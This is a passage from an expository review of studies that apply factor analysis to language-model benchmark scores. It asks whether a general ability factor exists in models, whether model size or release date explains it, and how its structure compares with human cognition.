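Later studies found one dominant factor in scores from different sources. Ilić and Gignac used scores from a public leaderboard. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, used scores published by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, compiled scores mainly from developers' own reports. Krakauer is one of the three researchers who argued that emergence requires a simpler internal organisation.

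| Study | Models | Benchmarks or tests | Method | Variance due to the first factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | Factor analysis | 66% |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | Factor analysis | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | Principal components | 90% |

Part of the gap between 66 and 90 per cent comes from a difference in method. Ilić and Gignac's tests had an average correlation of 0.73, and for 12 tests the formula above gives a first component that explains about 75 per cent of the variance. Their figure of 66 per cent is lower because they allowed for a second, smaller factor and for variance specific to each test.

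They considered several reasons why the factor might be stronger in models than in people. People get tired and lose concentration, which adds random error to their scores and weakens the correlations. Models don't get tired, and many of their tests had hundreds or thousands of questions, which also reduces error. But on the six shortest tests, with at most about 50 questions each, the average correlation was still 0.63. The tests were also more alike than those in a human intelligence battery. None was spatial, and nine of the 12 used questions from MMLU, so those nine shared a format and a source. Yet even the verbal parts of the Wechsler scales, which are also fairly alike, have an average correlation of only 0.55 to 0.60 in people.

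Ilić and Gignac call their factor "artificial general ability" to avoid claiming that it is intelligence. An intelligence test should use problems that are new to the person taking it, and a model may have already learned much of what these benchmarks test. If so, the factor would measure achievement, as a school exam does. Ilić and Gignac compare this with IBM's Watson, which beat two champions of the quiz show Jeopardy! in 2011 but was built for that purpose and would probably have done badly at reasoning. They left open whether the factor is achievement, although Krakauer describes them as having concluded that it is.

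A later analysis seems to contradict the finding of one dominant factor. *From Good Starts to Optimal Inference* (2026) applied factor analysis to the answers that 5,055 models gave to 858 questions and reported three factors, which it named quantitative reasoning, procedural commonsense and misconception resistance. They roughly match three of the benchmarks that supplied the questions: GSM8K, HellaSwag and TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat popular errors.

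The two results are compatible. Researchers can estimate from the data how many dimensions the scores need, but they choose which directions within them to call factors. This analysis used Varimax, which favors factors that each load strongly on a few questions and weakly on the rest. If there is a general factor, Varimax tends to divide it among several narrower ones. Ilić and Gignac used a bifactor model, which assumes one factor behind every test and adds smaller factors for the correlations it leaves unexplained. Finding three factors with Varimax is therefore poor evidence against a general factor. Because a bifactor model assumes a general factor from the start, finding one that way is also poor evidence that it is a real cause.

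Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, compared six possible structures using answers from more than 4,000 models on six benchmarks. They rejected the views that each benchmark measures a separate ability and that a single factor explains everything. They preferred a general factor with an additional factor for each benchmark, because this predicted answers well without being too flexible. But a benchmark's name does not fully describe what its questions have in common. Some pairs of questions were more strongly correlated than the preferred structure could explain, and the more flexible structures still fitted well when the team assigned questions to benchmarks at random.

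### Related models and rising scores

Statistical tests assume that cases are independent. Most of the models on a public leaderboard are adapted versions or mixtures of a few originals, so their scores resemble one another for reasons unrelated to the structure of ability. A thousand variants of one model therefore amount to far fewer than a thousand independent cases.

Ilić and Gignac began with 3,862 models and removed those too similar to others, using three filters of increasing strictness. These left 2,415, 1,599 and 591 models, and all three samples gave much the same result. Near-duplicates therefore probably don't explain the general factor. But the strictest filter compared models' names and parameter counts, so two adapted versions of the same original model could both stay in the sample if their names were different enough.

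Hardy and colleagues measured one consequence of this dependence, finding that a model's submitter accounted for about 9 per cent of the variation in scores and its architecture for 4 per cent. Differences between submitters probably reflect unrecorded choices about training data and methods. Most models also learn from overlapping collections of internet text. If one collection contains more good explanations of both algebra and history than another, models trained on it will do better in both subjects, even if the two draw on different abilities.

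Time can also produce a positive manifold. In a group of children aged 5 to 15, those with bigger feet know more words, because foot size and vocabulary both increase with age. Psychologists avoid this by comparing people of the same age. Developers design each new model to beat earlier ones on many benchmarks at once, so a sample of models released over several years resembles the group of children of different ages.

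Krakauer tested this explanation by removing the straight-line trend over time from each benchmark. Release date accounted for between 47 and 72 per cent of the variance in a benchmark's scores. Removing the trend reduced the first component's share of the variance from 90 to 77 per cent, and all ten correlations between the five benchmarks remained positive. Progress over time therefore explains only part of the factor. The adjustment doesn't remove differences in model size, because developers often release small and large models in the same month.

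### Whether the factor is weakening

Krakauer also divided the models into four periods and repeated the analysis on four benchmarks within each.

| Period | Models | Variance due to the first component |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

Krakauer's explanation is that every laboratory improved its models in the same way in the second period, by training larger ones on more text, so all abilities rose together. Laboratories then began to specialise in areas such as programming and long chains of reasoning, and their models became good at different things.

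The last figure can't support this account, because it comes from only four models. With so few models, the first component would account for roughly 60 per cent of the variance on average even if scores on the four benchmarks were unrelated. Krakauer acknowledges that four models are too few for a statistical test and calls the apparent second factor in this period only suggestive.

The evidence for the earlier fall, from 92 to 80 per cent, is slightly stronger. The fall was a little larger, from 92 to 77, when Krakauer added a fifth benchmark of graduate-level science questions. But each of those figures comes from seven models, and Krakauer tested only whether there was a general factor in each period, not whether it had become weaker. The models' average score also rose from 59 to 80 per cent, and scores bunch together as they approach the maximum, which shrinks the correlations between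 benchmarks. If the spread of scores on one benchmark halves, a correlation of 0.90 drops to about 0.72 even if the two benchmarks are related as before. Harder benchmarks could show whether the abilities have really separated.

Krakauer sees further evidence of specialisation in what remains after subtracting the first component. Seven of the ten correlations between benchmarks become negative, the average correlation is −0.24, and Krakauer concludes that models gain one ability at the expense of another. However, the subtraction makes the average negative whatever the models are like. When the loadings are nearly equal, as they were here, what remains of each model's scores must add up to about zero, so a model that scores above expectation on one benchmark must score below it on others. For K benchmarks with similar amounts of variance left over, the average correlation must be close to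 −1/(K − 1), or −0.25 for five benchmarks.

The remaining correlations include 0.59 between competition mathematics and graduate-level science, and 0.53 between school mathematics and programming. Krakauer interprets the first pair as tests of reasoning and the second as tests of carrying out procedures. But in separate analyses by period, the correlation between competition mathematics and science fell from 0.92 in the second period to 0.13 in the third, so this grouping may depend on the few models in the sample.

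### Whether the factor is model size

Differences in model size alone could produce a general factor. Suppose scores on each of ten tests correlate at 0.8 with the logarithm of model size, and nothing else connects the tests. Every pair of tests would then have a correlation of 0.64 (0.8 × 0.8), and the first principal component would account for 68 per cent of the variance. A researcher who didn't know the models' sizes might call this component general intelligence, even though its correlation with size would be 0.97 and the tests would be uncorrelated among models of the same size.

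In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) argues that the main factor found in earlier studies is largely a stand-in for scale. Psychologists designed factor models for people, who have no equivalent of a language model's size that predicts their scores, so factor models don't account for size. Kearns, who also worked on the review of 445 benchmarks by Bean and colleagues, also criticizes observational scaling laws, which predict one set of scores from another. He argues that they account for scale but ignore measurement error, and so treat the quirks of particular benchmarks as abilities.

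Kearns's alternative, the structured capabilities model, combines the two approaches. In simplified form, with a single ability, it has two equations:

ability = a + b·log(size) + remainder

score = c + λ·ability + error

In the first equation, ability can rise with size, but two models of the same size can still differ because of the remainder. The second relates ability to the score on a particular test, where λ is the loading and the error covers anything specific to that test, such as mislabelled answers. Under these equations, size affects scores only through ability. If there are several abilities, each has its own b, so one can grow quickly with size while another hardly changes.

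Kearns fitted this model and its two rivals to results from a public leaderboard. The structured model fitted better than the ordinary factor model on measures that penalise unnecessary complexity, and the dominant factor disappeared. That disappearance is partly built in, because the structured model already accounts for size, which the factor would otherwise stand in for. The structured model also predicted scores on held-out tasks more accurately than observational scaling laws did. This is stronger evidence, because a misleading account of the abilities would probably have made those predictions worse. The tasks all came from one collection, BIG-Bench Hard, so the result doesn't show how well the abilities would predict performance on a very different test.

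Parameter count seems to explain only part of the general factor in Ilić and Gignac's data. In the invented example, where size explains everything, size has a correlation of 0.97 with the first component. In their sample, the correlation between parameter count and the general factor was 0.54, or 0.62 when they compared ranks, so parameter count accounts for less than 40 per cent of the variation in the factor. But parameter count is an incomplete measure of scale, because compute also depends on the amount of training text. Most of the gain in the general factor came below about 10 billion parameters, and half the models had 7.2 billion or fewer.

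Hardy and colleagues separated the effect of model size on the general factor from its effect on each benchmark's own factor, controlling for who submitted each model and how they had adapted it. The table gives the estimated change for each tenfold increase in parameters.

| Factor | Change |
|---|---|
| General | 1.05 |
| MMLU-Pro (difficult exam questions) | 0.52 |
| MATH Level 5 (competition mathematics) | 0.13 |
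| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 0.07 |
| MuSR (reasoning about long stories) | 0.04 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (mixed difficult tasks) | −0.05 |
| IFEval (following exact instructions) | −0.08 |

Larger models did better on graduate-level science, but almost entirely because they did better in general. Only MMLU-Pro scores, which depend heavily on knowledge, rose with size much more than this general improvement would explain. Fine-tuning a model to follow instructions raised the IFEval factor by 1.82, more than any realistic increase in size would have. Hardy and colleagues also found that the general factor's relation to size was much more stable than that of raw benchmark scores, which varied with the benchmark and the submitter.

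These results support part of Kearns's argument. The general factor depends on size far more than the narrower factors do, so a study that ignores size will mix the general factor with size. But the factor can be strongly related to size without being the same thing. Children's vocabulary increases with age, but children of the same age still differ in vocabulary, and those differences predict other things about them.

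### Comparing the structure in people and models

A general factor in models would be better evidence of human-like intelligence if the abilities beneath it were also arranged as they are in people. Ilić and Gignac chose their tests to represent four broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory: reasoning, mathematical knowledge, reading, and specialised knowledge. This four-part structure gave no sensible fit to the models' scores. The tests of reading and specialised knowledge formed a single group, and the tests of the other two abilities did not form groups. HellaSwag, one of the reasoning tests, correlated at 0.95 with WinoGrande, which they had classed as a reading test, but at only 0.45 with a test of mathematical reasoning.

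The tests may explain some of this. Ilić and Gignac admit that their reasoning tests were at best acceptable, and a study of schoolchildren had found a correlation of 0.91 between reading and specialised knowledge, so those two abilities are hard to separate in people too. The result shows that these benchmarks don't measure the four abilities separately in models. It would be stronger evidence against the human theory if people had taken the same 12 tests and their scores had formed the expected groups.

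Haznitrama and colleagues did give people and models the same kinds of task. They adapted three tests that psychologists use to examine particular mental functions:

- Raven's matrices, in which the test-taker works out the missing part of a pattern
- a search for tokens hidden in boxes, which requires keeping track of the boxes already opened
- a card-sorting game whose rule changes without warning

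Ten models took these tests, and their average scores correlated at 0.86 with their average scores on 11 ordinary benchmarks. Psychologists regard Raven's matrices as a standard measure of reasoning in people, but the models' scores on the picture version had a correlation of only 0.09 with the benchmark average. With only ten models, though, the true correlation for the picture version could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.57 to 0.68.

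People and models also failed in different ways. In the search task, 11 people averaged 0.90 out of 1 from memory and 0.98 when they could see a record of their earlier moves, so their main difficulty was remembering. The models always had the record, but several scored close to zero on the harder picture version. GPT-5's score in one picture condition rose from 0.63 to 0.99 when the researchers added a text description that contained no new information, so its difficulty was evidently in using what was in the picture.

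The team then compared which parts of the tests were hardest for each person and model. The rank correlation between two people was typically 0.79. Gemini 3 Pro's correlation with people was also 0.79, and GPT-5's was 0.72. For the other eight models, it was near zero or negative. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 were also the strongest models tested, so the order of difficulty may become more like people's as models improve. However, two models are too few to establish a trend, and a model that gets better at reading pictures could move closer to people without reasoning any more like them.

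Researchers can make a finer comparison one question at a time. Differential item functioning is a method for finding questions that people from two groups answer differently even though they have the same overall ability, so it is a practical way to look for failures of measurement invariance. Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues apply it to human students and chatbots in *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning*. This can reveal differences that a comparison of factors would miss, because both groups might have a strong general factor but do badly on quite different questions.

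The human structure breaks down more completely on personality questionnaires. Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024), in *Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables*, compared people with three language models on two such questionnaires and concluded that the human traits may not exist in the models. In *Personality Without Persons?*, four of the five major personality traits almost merged into one, with correlations of at least 0.92, and differences between models accounted for only 3 per cent of the variation in scores. Ability tests distinguish between models better, because models' scores differ greatly and the differences are consistent across tests.

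### Support for the strong hypothesis, or circularity

A general factor that rises with scale could give the strong scaling hypothesis a single rule covering many abilities, which it now lacks. Researchers could forecast a larger model's position on the factor from its training compute, then use each test's loading to forecast its score on that test. Hardy and colleagues found that the general factor has a more stable relation to size than raw scores do, which suggests that such a rule might work better than separate forecasts for each benchmark.

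Whether the charge of circularity holds depends on how advocates use the factor. Factor analysis uses only test scores, not model sizes, so the first factor could have been unrelated to size. Its correlation with size is therefore a real finding, and it supports the modest claim that larger models tend to do better on a wide range of tests.

It is circular to cite the correlations between tests as proof that models have general intelligence, and then cite the general factor's growth with model size as proof that scale produces it. If differences in model size cause most of the correlations, the factor will rise with size whatever the tests measure. Foot size, vocabulary and running speed would also yield a strong general factor in a group of children of different ages. That factor would rise with age, but this wouldn't show that growing older increases a single ability behind all three.

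Comparing models trained with the same compute would help separate these possibilities. If their scores on different tests were still strongly correlated, something besides scale would have to connect the tests, and researchers could then ask whether it also grows with scale. If the correlations disappeared, "general ability" would be little more than another name for scale. The strong hypothesis could still be true in that case, because it says that abilities appear as loss falls and doesn't require them to share a cause. But its advocates could no longer cite a shared general ability as a reason to expect a model that improves on tested tasks to improve on untested ones.

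The existing studies also relate the factor to parameter counts or release dates, which are the wrong measures of scale for testing the strong hypothesis, because it ties ability to loss. Models with the same number of parameters can have quite different losses, and most leaderboard models have had further training, which does not necessarily lower their loss.

Factor analysis is least useful for testing the claim that new abilities emerge. It needs scores that vary between models. If every model scores zero on a task, researchers cannot calculate that task's correlation with other tasks, so an ability that no model has yet cannot appear in the factor. Once a few models acquire the ability, researchers can calculate its loading and may find that it fits the general pattern, but this does not show whether they could have forecast its arrival.
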